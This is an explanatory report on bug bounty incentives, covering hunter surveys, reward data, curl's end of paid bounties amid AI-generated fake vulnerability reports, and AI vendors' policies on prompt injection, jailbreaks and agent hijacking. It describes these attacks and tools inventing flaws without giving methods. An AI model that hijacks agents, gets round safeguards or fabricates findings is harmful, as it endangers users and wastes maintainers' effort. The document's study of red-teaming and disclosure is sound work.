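Security researchers who hunt for bounties complain most about how companies respond. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their participation. They then had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people.

The researchers converted bug hunters' ratings into a "worth" for each factor. The probability that a hunter rates one challenge above another is the first challenge's worth divided by the sum of both worths. Slow or missing replies ranked first among 16 challenges, with a worth of 0.130. Disappointing decisions, such as a company downgrading a bug's severity and paying less, ranked second at 0.120. By this formula, a hunter would rate slow replies above disappointing decisions only 52% of the time, so the two are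 nearly tied. Unclear scope had a worth of 0.082, and a hunter would rate slow replies above it 61% of the time.

Fear of legal threats came second to last, with a score of 0.028, but hunters still value legal protection. They ranked a safe harbor fifth of 15 factors in choosing a program and fourth of 10 benefits of bug bounties. Those who take part have mostly found programs that permit their work, and anyone too frightened to start was unlikely to be in the sample. The South Australian survey has a similar limitation. It found that fear of discipline was not a major barrier, but the reporting system gave staff immunity by law.

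Akgul and colleagues first asked separately why hunters leave programs and what challenges they face, but merged the two lists before the rating survey because the answers overlapped so much. Their ranking therefore shows what annoys hunters most, which is probably related to what makes them quit but may not be the same. Money was the highest-rated benefit, so a hunter may put up with slow replies from a program that pays well.

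Researchers who find flaws at companies without a bounty program can struggle to find anyone to tell. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) describes researchers' attempts to warn services whose text-message links exposed users' personal data. Only five of the services had a section on their security policy, and only two of those offered a page for reporting bugs. The researchers once spent about 15 minutes explaining a flaw by phone to a representative and then a manager. The company promised to follow up but never did, and the flaw remained.

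Written policies don't always make clear what is in scope or what legal risks reporters face. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a German study of vulnerability disclosure, cites earlier research that found many legal references in such policies but little about out-of-scope reports or legal consequences. A researcher who needs a lawyer to understand the rules may reasonably decide not to report.

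### How far to trust stated reasons

Surveys and interviews can reveal details that counts miss, such as the missing dose on a Ugandan form or the meeting that junior doctors don't attend. They are much less reliable for estimating how common a reason is, partly because the people who answer may not be typical.

| Group surveyed | Answers analyzed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese residents | 5,810 | 76% |
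| South Australian doctors and nurses | 773 | 73% |
| UK veterinary staff | 260 | Unknown; under 1% of the profession |
| Bug hunters who rated factors | 159 | Unknown; at most about 27% of those contacted directly |
| Finnish pharmacists, doctors and nurses | 132 | Unknown |
| NHS hospital staff | 73 | Unknown |

People who have given up on a system have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Davies and colleagues note that if all British veterinary staff reported as often as their respondents said they did, authorities and drug companies would receive many more reports than they do. The respondents may have been unusually interested in drug safety or misremembered how often they reported. None of the 65 studies reviewed by García-Abeijon and colleagues described the people who didn't respond. The participants' quotations in the interview studies show that a motive exists, but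 researchers or managers chose the participants, so the number who voice a motive is weak evidence of how common it is.

People's stated willingness to report can also differ greatly from what they do. In a Korean survey of 1,000 people included in the review by Aslam and colleagues, 59.2% were willing to report a drug reaction but only 3.4% had ever done so, though some of the others may never have had a reaction. In Pakistan, brochures and talks with pharmacists raised the share of patients who intended to report from 57.2% to 99.3%, but those figures don't measure how many later did. A pharmacy campaign in Scotland did not significantly change the number of reports patients actually submitted.

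People can also underestimate what would influence them, as the Swedish doctors who doubted the value of a small bonus may have done. Ugandan workers, by contrast, asked for payment. Some already received bonuses for good maternity care, and people who hope to be paid have a reason to tell researchers that money would help.

### Stated wishes and trial results

The reasons people give for not starting to report fit the trial evidence fairly well. Many say they don't know what or how to report, and education sessions roughly tripled drug-reaction reports in the pooled trials, though the certainty of that evidence was low. Many say reporting takes too long, and an easier reporting app raised reports by 73% in the Ugandan trial. In South Australia, 48.1% of nurses said they forgot to report when the ward was busy, which fits the hospital campaigns whose gains disappeared once reminders stopped.

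The evidence on feedback points in the same direction, but there is much less of it. In the Swedish trial, doctors who got a fuller reply were more likely to report again. That reply was close to the practical help the Ugandan worker wanted, whereas respondents to the veterinary survey were asked about hearing what action had been taken. The trial didn't test the effect of getting no reply, which is what many people complain about.

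Programs without a control group give mixed evidence on whether replies keep people reporting. Repeat reporting rose in Iowa once residents got replies, but German doctors' reporting faded despite phone calls, and American pilots keep reporting even though they hear almost nothing about the outcome. Silence quite likely makes some people stop, since clinicians and bug hunters in very different systems complain about it. But how much they complain is a poor guide to how many more reports a reply would bring.

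A program that can link each person's reports could test whether telling people what happened to their report brings them back. It could find everyone who filed one report and then nothing for a year, tell a randomly chosen half what happened to their report, and compare the two halves' later reports. If it first asked everyone why they had stopped, it could also check whether those who said they stopped because they never heard back were the ones who returned.

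## Records from software bug bounties

Bug bounty programs record every submission, verdict and payment, so researchers can see when people stop reporting and whether more money brings them back. Surveys show that slow replies annoy bounty hunters, but not what hunters do in response.

### From submission to payment

At Google, a security engineer first checks whether a reported flaw is real and how much damage it could do, which can take a couple of weeks. If the report passes, the engineer files a bug with the product team, and a panel usually decides on the reward two or three weeks later. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that most reports never lead to a filed bug. Google tells hunters why it closed their reports, and they can dispute the decision.

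The reward depends largely on the flaw's severity. The project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, grades flaws as low, medium, high or critical. It used to pay $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN, a Linux news site. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, thinks reporters labeled everything critical because the reward was higher.

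Bounties paid only for bugs that counted as security flaws, so hunters and maintainers often argued over whether a bug qualified. In 2022 a hunter reported that a malicious server could trap curl in an endless loop. Stenberg ruled it an ordinary bug because it seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers, and the hunter disagreed. Stenberg described the case in a blog post archived with *The pressure*, a later post about his workload.

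When two hunters find the same flaw, only the first gets paid. Sridhar and Ng point out in *Hacking for good* (2021) that slow repairs make such duplicates more likely, because others can keep finding the flaw until the company fixes it. The median time to resolution in their data was 52 days. If hunters come across a particular flaw once every 100 days on average, there is about a 40% chance that someone will find it again during those 52 days and earn nothing.

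The data came from HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. It gives each bug hunter a reputation score, which falls when a program rejects a report as not applicable. Private programs invite hunters with suitable skills, while public ones accept reports from anyone on the platform. Public programs attract 3.5 times as many hunters on average as private ones, but they receive about ten times as many invalid reports, or nearly three times as many per hunter.

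### Why hunters move to new programs

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied rewards from 35 public HackerOne programs up to February 2016. In the paper's model, each bug a hunter finds in a program makes them less likely to find another there, because one person's skills and habits of mind can uncover only so many. Rewards rise for later bugs, but too slowly to make up for the falling chance of finding them.

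A simplified example with invented numbers shows why bug hunters leave a program. Suppose a hunter has a 50% chance of finding a first bug worth $1,000, so the search is worth $500 on average. After each find, the chance of finding another bug falls to 60% of what it was and the reward rises by 30%, so the second search is worth $390 and the third $304. The first search in a newly opened program is worth $500 again, so the hunter does better by switching after one bug.

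In the bounty records, the expected payoff from a single program fell by about 27% each time a hunter's bug count there doubled, but across all programs combined it rose by about 14% per doubling. A curve fitted to the data also implies that a typical program received a quarter as many valid reports in its 32nd week as in its first.

These figures measure repeat reporting, since they count the paid reports each person files. They are weaker evidence about why people stop, because Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours spent searching or on rejected reports. Few hunters reach a tenth bug in one program. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding more bugs, but the same pattern would appear if hunters left because of slow replies.

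They also found that each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Sridhar and Ng found no clear effect in a larger, later dataset. They suggest that the earlier result may have arisen because companies opened new programs when existing ones were getting many reports. But that would bias the estimate upward, so it can't explain a negative result. A better explanation for the difference is that Sridhar and Ng's sample contained only programs that started out private, which tend to have a steadier group of bug hunters.

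### What higher pay buys

Sridhar and Ng analyzed more than 50,000 valid reports that HackerOne programs received between 2014 and 2020. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that reports rise 0.1% to 0.2% when pay rises 1%. The median program received four valid reports a month, and their regression implies that doubling its average bounty would add about half a report.

The estimate counts all valid reports together, so it doesn't separate new reporters from returning ones or serious flaws from minor ones. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that it is probably too low because they could not adjust for severity. A program that receives a few serious bugs pays a high average bounty for a small number of reports, which makes high pay look ineffective. Sridhar and Ng corrected for reverse causation in two other variables, repair time and the number of new programs, but not in pay.

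A better test came in July 2024, when Google raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July. Their data cover 957 bugs from 487 people, plus two other Google bounties that did not change their posted rewards.

| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
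|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| All, in the two comparison bounties | 14.9 | 16.5 | +76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, but both are less trustworthy than the monthly counts because they rely on average rewards, which depend partly on which bugs hunters find. In the comparison bounties, the average reward rose by 76% although posted rewards had not changed.

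The evidence is strongest for an increase in valuable reports. Exceptional reports tripled, and bugs in the top tier, which covers products where a flaw could have global impact, rose by three a month. Some of the top-tier increase may be due to relabeling, because Google also changed its product categories in July. The 37% rise in all bugs is less certain, because it disappears when Wang and colleagues exclude bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separately advertised bounty that October. The increases in top-tier and exceptional reports remain after that exclusion.

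If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, the additional bugs were expensive, at roughly $11,500 each. Multiplying the number of bugs by the average reward gives monthly spending of about $53,000 before the rewards rose and $202,000 after. Much of the extra money went to bugs that hunters would have reported at the old rates.

Of the three studies, only this one separates newcomers from people who had reported before. The number of first-time reporters each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them found unusually many bugs. Returning reporters also contributed a larger share of the top-tier and exceptional reports. Higher pay therefore seems to have led experienced reporters to look for more valuable bugs and attracted a few skilled newcomers, without persuading many more people to try.

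Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing bug hunters into professionals and people who stumble on a bug while using a product. The second group will report a bug if the reward is enough to justify writing it up, and raising the reward beyond that hardly changes what they do.

### Dependence on a few hunters

Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of HackerOne's hunters sent nearly 40% of valid reports, about nine times as many per person as the rest. If half of this top group left and nobody else found their bugs, valid reports would fall by about 20%. To make up the loss, the platform would need about 31 newcomers for every 100 hunters it had before, if the newcomers reported at the average rate of the other 93%.

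The actual loss would probably be smaller, because hunters often find the same flaws. Maillart and colleagues even recommend that programs focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have done well. Programs with twice as many hunters received slightly more than twice as many bug reports, while each person's contribution to a program was limited. But popular programs may simply have more bugs to find.

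Google's results are a reason to keep experienced researchers too. Experienced researchers found more of the most valuable bugs after the pay improved, so they had not run out of bugs to find. Software also changes constantly, which gives people who know a product well new code to examine.

AI lets one company be a major reporter. AISLE (2026), a security firm, said its analyzer had found six new vulnerabilities in curl, around the time of a release with a record 18. Such a firm can stop scanning whenever its business changes, but others can run similar tools on the same code, so its departure might matter less than losing an expert with rare skills.

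### Why curl stopped paying

curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to January 31, 2026, and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For most of that time, roughly one report in seven was valid. That share fell sharply in 2025, when the project began receiving large numbers of what Stenberg calls AI slop, meaning reports that look professional but describe flaws that don't exist. His posts give these figures:

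| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) |
| Start of the bounty to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026, without payment | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Around May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not given |

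About 20% of submissions to curl's bug bounty in the first half of 2025 were AI slop, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). AI had probably also misled the people who sent some of the other reports, though those reports showed no obvious signs of it. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability (Rudra, 2026, *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun*).

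A false report takes longer to dismiss when it looks convincing. In December 2023, someone with a decent HackerOne reputation submitted a neatly written report of a memory error with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, then spent part of the day asking for clarification and getting more invented details. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows another fake report, which included a made-up debugging session for a function that did not exist.

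Stenberg hoped that ending payment would remove the reason for submitting such reports. He also complained that some reporters argued at length for a higher severity but did little to help fix the problem. Money can't be the whole explanation for curl's trouble, because HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg said he didn't know why curl had it worse.

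### What happened without payment

In February 2026 curl stopped paying for bug reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports dropped substantially. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1 because GitHub lacked features it needed, such as private comments among the security team. It still offered no money, yet reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says slop was no longer a problem.

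The February drop is weak evidence that payment had kept the number of reports high, because the project changed platforms at the same time and the drop lasted only about a month. The later rise is better evidence that people can keep submitting many reports without pay. AI had made searching for flaws so easy that people no longer needed much of a reward to do it.

Better AI tools probably also explain most of the improvement in quality. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, runs its own bounty, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Still, the end of payment may have helped by discouraging people who submitted AI output without checking it.

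The project now had to read six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, instead of about 20. But there were many more reports, and the good ones took longer to assess, from hours to days each. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October 2026, hundreds of reports had arrived over a few months, and that AI had played a part in every one. He found them typically accurate but far too long, and said AI was still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

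A scan by Anthropic shows the same weakness. After a curl maintainer signed the project up for the scanning service, it received a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) considered the reports high in quality but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

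Other programs also changed their rules in 2026. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programs in the 2024 study. Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*) attributed the halt to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. It was temporary, according to Keverenge (2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

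Google's reviewers were still struggling with invalid reports months after Stenberg said that slop had practically disappeared at curl. Google was paying for reports and curl was not, which fits the idea that money attracts careless reports. But the two programs differ in many other ways, and they may not use the same definition of an invalid report.

### How volume can drive away careful reporters

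Paying anyone who finds a bug and making reports easy to file bring in more reports, including more bad ones. A team that can assess 10 reports a week can keep up with 8. If 12 arrive each week, the backlog grows by two a week, and after half a year 52 reports are waiting. Someone who then files a carefully researched report waits more than five weeks for an answer. The team can't move good reports to the front because it has to read them to know which ones are good.

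AI widens this gap because it cuts the cost of producing a report much more than the cost of checking one. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time.

The claim that slow replies make careful people leave has less support in program records than in surveys. In the version of Sridhar and Ng's regression that best controls for differences between programs, an extra 30 days to resolve reports was associated with about one fewer valid report a month. The 95% interval runs from nearly three fewer to almost one more, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none. Resolution time also differs from time to a first reply, which may matter more to reporters.

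curl's experience doesn't settle the question either. In September 2025, when slop was already a serious problem, someone on the team still answered a new report within an hour on average, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. The maintainers protected reporters from delay by working harder themselves. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his time on security reports and might soon have to reduce his hours. At curl, the people most at risk of giving up were those reading the reports.

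### Remedies and their cost to newcomers

curl first tried asking reporters whether they had used AI. LWN reports that people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't stop the reports.

An entry fee would make careless reporting expensive, but it is hard to set at the right level. If a careless sender has a 1% chance of getting a report accepted as a $500 flaw, the expected reward is $5, so a $10 fee means losing money on average. If the sender hopes for $10,000 at the same odds, the expected reward is $100 and the fee won't deter them. A careful newcomer with a 25% chance at $500 would gain on average but lose the fee three times out of four. In a program that pays no rewards, a fee would mean charging people who are volunteering their help.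 Stenberg rejected entry fees because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real flaws to report.

Reputation thresholds deal with the problem of new accounts, which have no reputation, but they also shut out honest beginners. HackerOne's chief executive told Sridhar and Ng that earning a high reputation takes at least two or three years. A strict threshold could turn away people like the skilled newcomers who joined Google's bounty after the 2024 increase. A separate public scheme, like GitHub's, at least gives beginners a way to prove themselves. Reputation scores are also imperfect, as the fake report of December 2023 shows.

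Requiring proof that the team can run seems the most promising remedy. A written account or a pasted debugging session is easy to fake, but a small test program either triggers the flaw or doesn't. curl already uses about 200 automated checks to filter proposed code changes, and Stenberg says this keeps low-quality changes from wasting people's time. Newcomers once needed considerable skill to write such a test program, but AI can now often produce one from a prompt or two. A test program can't show whether a real bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability, which was the main problem with Anthropic's 45 findings.

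Programs can also pay more for good evidence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that bounties will increasingly reward reports that are easy to verify and act on, and cites Google's recent changes to its Android and Chrome rewards as an early sign. Paying more for good evidence keeps a program open to beginners only if the program shows them what a good report looks like.

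Some remedies are meant to make triage easier without turning anyone away. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The project has also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. That saves work, but people who would once have earned credit for a vulnerability may now be told they found an ordinary bug.

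Under curl's current policy, a member of the security team acknowledges each report and explains any rejection, so reporters still learn the outcome even though they are no longer paid. The project also asks them to write briefly and in their own words, which takes a careful person a few minutes.

Ending payment takes a possible income away from newcomers. Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that 27% of bounty hunters were full-time students, and the median bounty was $800. Google's results suggest that a program that cut rewards would also lose some of its most valuable reports. Curl shows little sign of this, since its confirmed vulnerabilities reached a record in 2026, but cheaper AI searches could be hiding a loss of skilled people. The project publishes many of its closed reports, so a researcher could count how many people who reported flaws for money have reported any since payment ended.

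## AI bug bounties and disclosure policies

Arguments like those at curl over whether an ordinary bug counts as a vulnerability are harder to settle when the product is an AI model. A chatbot that invents a court case has plainly failed, but engineers can't trace the failure to a faulty line of code, and the company may already have said it won't accept such reports.

### What 264 vendors accept

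Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that make AI products, chosen from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, they searched the main bounty platforms, a directory of websites' security contact files, and the wider web, then checked the company's own site. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. The study first appeared in 2025, and the version published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 has the same main figures.

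Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided what those policies said about AI into 422 passages and sorted the passages by theme. As a check, two of them separately sorted the same 100 passages and reached a kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then counted the policies that accept or exclude each type of failure.

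| Failure | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planted text that redirects a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages count only policies that name the failure, so they are based on very few companies. If one of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks began accepting them, the share would rise from 27% to 36%. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, but one policy out of seven is 14%. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. Vendors accept failures that resemble ordinary security flaws, such as leaked data or a stolen model, and are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model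 writes.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures. Content safety made up 41% of the incidents, with discrimination and toxic content accounting for 26% and misinformation for 15%. They write in their introduction that most public incidents concern content safety, but 41% is not a majority. It is still far higher than the 5% of vendors that accept content safety reports.

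The gap between 41% and 5% probably overstates the mismatch. The database relies heavily on news stories, which tend to cover failures the public can see, while companies may fix security flaws quietly. The 5% also counts every vendor equally, although OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of the company mentions in the incidents. And eight vendors that won't pay for content failures, including OpenAI and GitHub, still accept reports of them through a form or contact address.

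The most common type of policy, used by 115 companies (44%), allowed outsiders to report flaws but left unclear whether AI failures counted. Some of these companies act on reports of AI failures. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy never mentions AI. But outsiders only learn whether a company welcomes such a report after they have done the work.

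### When a report is out of scope

Rejecting a report as out of scope may stop a person from reporting again, even if the company explains the decision. In the simple model of the reporter's decision, p is the reporter's estimate of the chance that a report gets used. Each unanswered report lowers p only a little, because the next one might do better. But a scope rule applies to every later report of the same type, so someone who learns that a company never accepts reports of hallucinations should cut p for those reports to almost zero after one rejection.

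A professional bug hunter can switch to flaws that the company accepts. An ordinary user who noticed a false answer probably has no data leak to report next, and may well stop reporting after the first rejection. Hunters on HackerOne can also lose reputation by reporting flaws that a company doesn't accept.

Nobody appears to have measured how many people stop reporting after such a rejection. Piao and colleagues left the effect of policies on reporting to future research, but the 205 changes they found in companies' AI rules between 2018 and 2025 suggest a way to study it. Suppose a company stopped accepting jailbreaks in June. A bounty platform could compare people whose jailbreak reports it accepted in May with people whose similar reports it rejected in July, and count how many in each group reported anything in the following year. The two groups should be fairly alike, though people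 who submit a jailbreak after the change may be those who don't read the rules.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws. It covers cases where an attacker's text takes over someone's AI agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. Other harmful actions by agents qualify if the reporter can show that the harm is plausible and material. The program also accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and of ways around the company's account bans and controls on automated use.

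OpenAI requires a reported agent hijack to work at least half the time. This saves it from investigating flukes, but the threshold is hard to apply reliably with only a few trials. If an analyst tries each attack ten times and accepts those that work at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of 60% would be rejected about one time in six, while one with a true rate of 40% would be accepted more than a third of the time.

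An unreliable attack can also do a lot of damage if it is easy to repeat. One that works 5% of the time would hijack about 500 of 10,000 agents. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high for this sort of reason. It also quotes a more flexible part of the program's rules, which says OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the reporter can show that it wasn't a fluke.

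OpenAI's public bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. The company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers must apply to join. It considers reports of other flaws case by case, provided the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A faulty permission check meets the remediation requirement much more easily than a model's tendency to give bad medical advice.

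The top reward is $7,500, for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible problem with recommended fixes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Few people have earned anything so far. Within days of the launch, OpenAI had rewarded two reports at an average of $500, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The forum post, written later in 2026, counted six rewards and a recent average of $250, the program's minimum. OpenAI's separate security bounty had paid for reports of 409 flaws since April 2023, or about 12 a month (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*).

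Six rewards could mean that OpenAI's agents are hard to hijack, which is the most likely explanation according to the post. They could also mean that few people are looking, or that the rules exclude most of what people find. Readers can't tell these explanations apart unless OpenAI publishes how many reports it received and why it rejected the rest.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge bounty reports within three business days and to do its best to keep reporters informed. Many vendors promise less. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 65% of policies that mentioned AI included a service commitment, usually a response time, compared with 31% of those that didn't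 mention AI.

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through separate, restricted programs. The maximum reward was $15,000 in its 2024 program, $25,000 in May 2025 and, according to the forum post, $35,000 in 2026. When the May 2025 program ended after about a week, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced that participants would move to a successor program. This should make experienced testers more likely to keep reporting, because they didn't have to start again. Anthropic also opened a public form for reporting jailbreaks that month. According to the forum post, Anthropic promised to contact people within seven days if their submissions succeeded, but did not say that it would pay them.

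Google started a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025 after admitting that the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear" (TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But according to the forum post, Google rewards reports of harmful actions that result from prompt injection. Both accounts can be true if Google pays for what an attack achieves and not for the injection itself.

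| Program | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | The public | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evaded bans | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biological risk | Approved applicants | A jailbreak that works on all five set questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Approved or invited testers | New jailbreaks that work on a wide range of set questions | $35,000 |
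| Google, AI products | The public | Harmful agent actions, data leaks, stolen models | $20,000 |

Google's new AI bug bounty pays up to $30,000, according to TechRadar. In the two years before the program began, Google paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws. Per year, that is roughly 2% of its total bounty payments, judging by the $11.8 million that SQ Magazine reports for 2024. People who report bugs to Google's main bounty program usually wait about a month for a reward decision.

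Microsoft offered $2,000 to $15,000 for AI flaws in 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had since changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to refine how it evaluates and prices reports. It also publishes a table that grades the severity of AI flaws, so hunters can estimate what a finding is worth before they spend days on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded no bounty program for model vulnerabilities at several large developers, and Meta accepted only privacy and security issues.

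Companies also differ on when reporters may publish. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose flaws, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. Its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it also refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. SQ Magazine describes a 90-day disclosure window at Google, which gives reporters a date to plan around. The OpenAI and Anthropic jailbreak programs in the table require confidentiality agreements. For academics, whose careers depend on publishing, that restriction can outweigh the bounty.

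### Failures with no single fix

Companies have a serious argument for excluding content failures from their bounties. When a hunter reports an ordinary software flaw, an engineer changes the code, checks that the attack no longer works and closes the case. Retraining or filtering a language model usually makes a failure rarer without eliminating it, because the model produces its answers from learned probabilities. If retraining cuts dangerous answers on a medical topic from 2% to 0.5%, anyone who asks 200 questions on that topic can still expect to find a dangerous answer and report it.

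Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as telling bug hunters that such problems "cannot be fixed directly". Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be infeasible. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* add that the risk of abuse often comes from a useful feature, which should be protected against large-scale misuse rather than simply switched off.

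Among the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, eight rejected AI failures for lack of demonstrated impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, five because the failure was hard to reproduce and four because the risk was low. Only two said they couldn't patch the failure. Researchers who report failures can therefore dispute some rejections, since impact and acceptable risk are matters of judgment.

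Duplicate reports are also a practical problem. A failure with no complete fix can attract reports indefinitely, whereas reports of an ordinary flaw stop once the company fixes it. Google (2023) ruled out rewards for issues it already knew about. Anthropic pays only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It also warns that it will probably close new reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates, because it is working on a broad fix. A company that applied the rule about underlying causes strictly could treat nearly all jailbreaks as one flaw, the model's failure to refuse reliably.

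Paying for every hallucination would be easy to exploit. If a model gets one answer in 100 wrong and the company pays $5 for each error, someone could earn about $500 by running a script that asks 10,000 questions, and the company would learn little. Keverenge notes that Google warned about invented and low-impact AI reports in March 2026, months before it paused part of its open-source program.

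Piao and colleagues reply that vendors are admitting to selling products they can never fully fix. They recommend that vendors track content failures through separate safety channels and share data with outside researchers, but they don't ask vendors to pay bounties for these failures. The forum post goes further and proposes rewards for jailbreaks that give real help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues that someone trying to build a biological weapon needs a jailbreak to work only once. It also recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, which would save hunters from working on things that earn nothing.

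The private campaigns weaken the claim that jailbreaks don't suit bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic made success easy to judge by choosing the questions in advance and stating what a jailbreak had to achieve. Anthropic was also testing filters around the model, which it can update separately from the model. But this method works only for harms that a company has already thought of. It doesn't reward a user who finds an unexpected failure, though outside reports of such failures ought to be the most valuable.

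A possible compromise is to pay testers for measuring a pattern of failures. A tester who shows that a model gives wrong doses for one class of drugs in 60 of 200 varied questions gives the company a failure rate and a set of questions for checking whether retraining helped. Such a report is much harder to produce with a careless script, and the company can add later duplicates to the same measurement.

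### Protection from lawsuits and bans

Researchers may need to break a company's terms of use to find a failure. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing images. Replacing suspended accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

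A ban stops a person from reporting more failures because they can no longer test the product. It can also discourage others. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder topics or shared findings only with close contacts because they were unsure how companies would react. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out those who were too afraid to do it.

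Suspended users often had little idea what to do next. Of the seven companies compared in the paper, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing a rule. The researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

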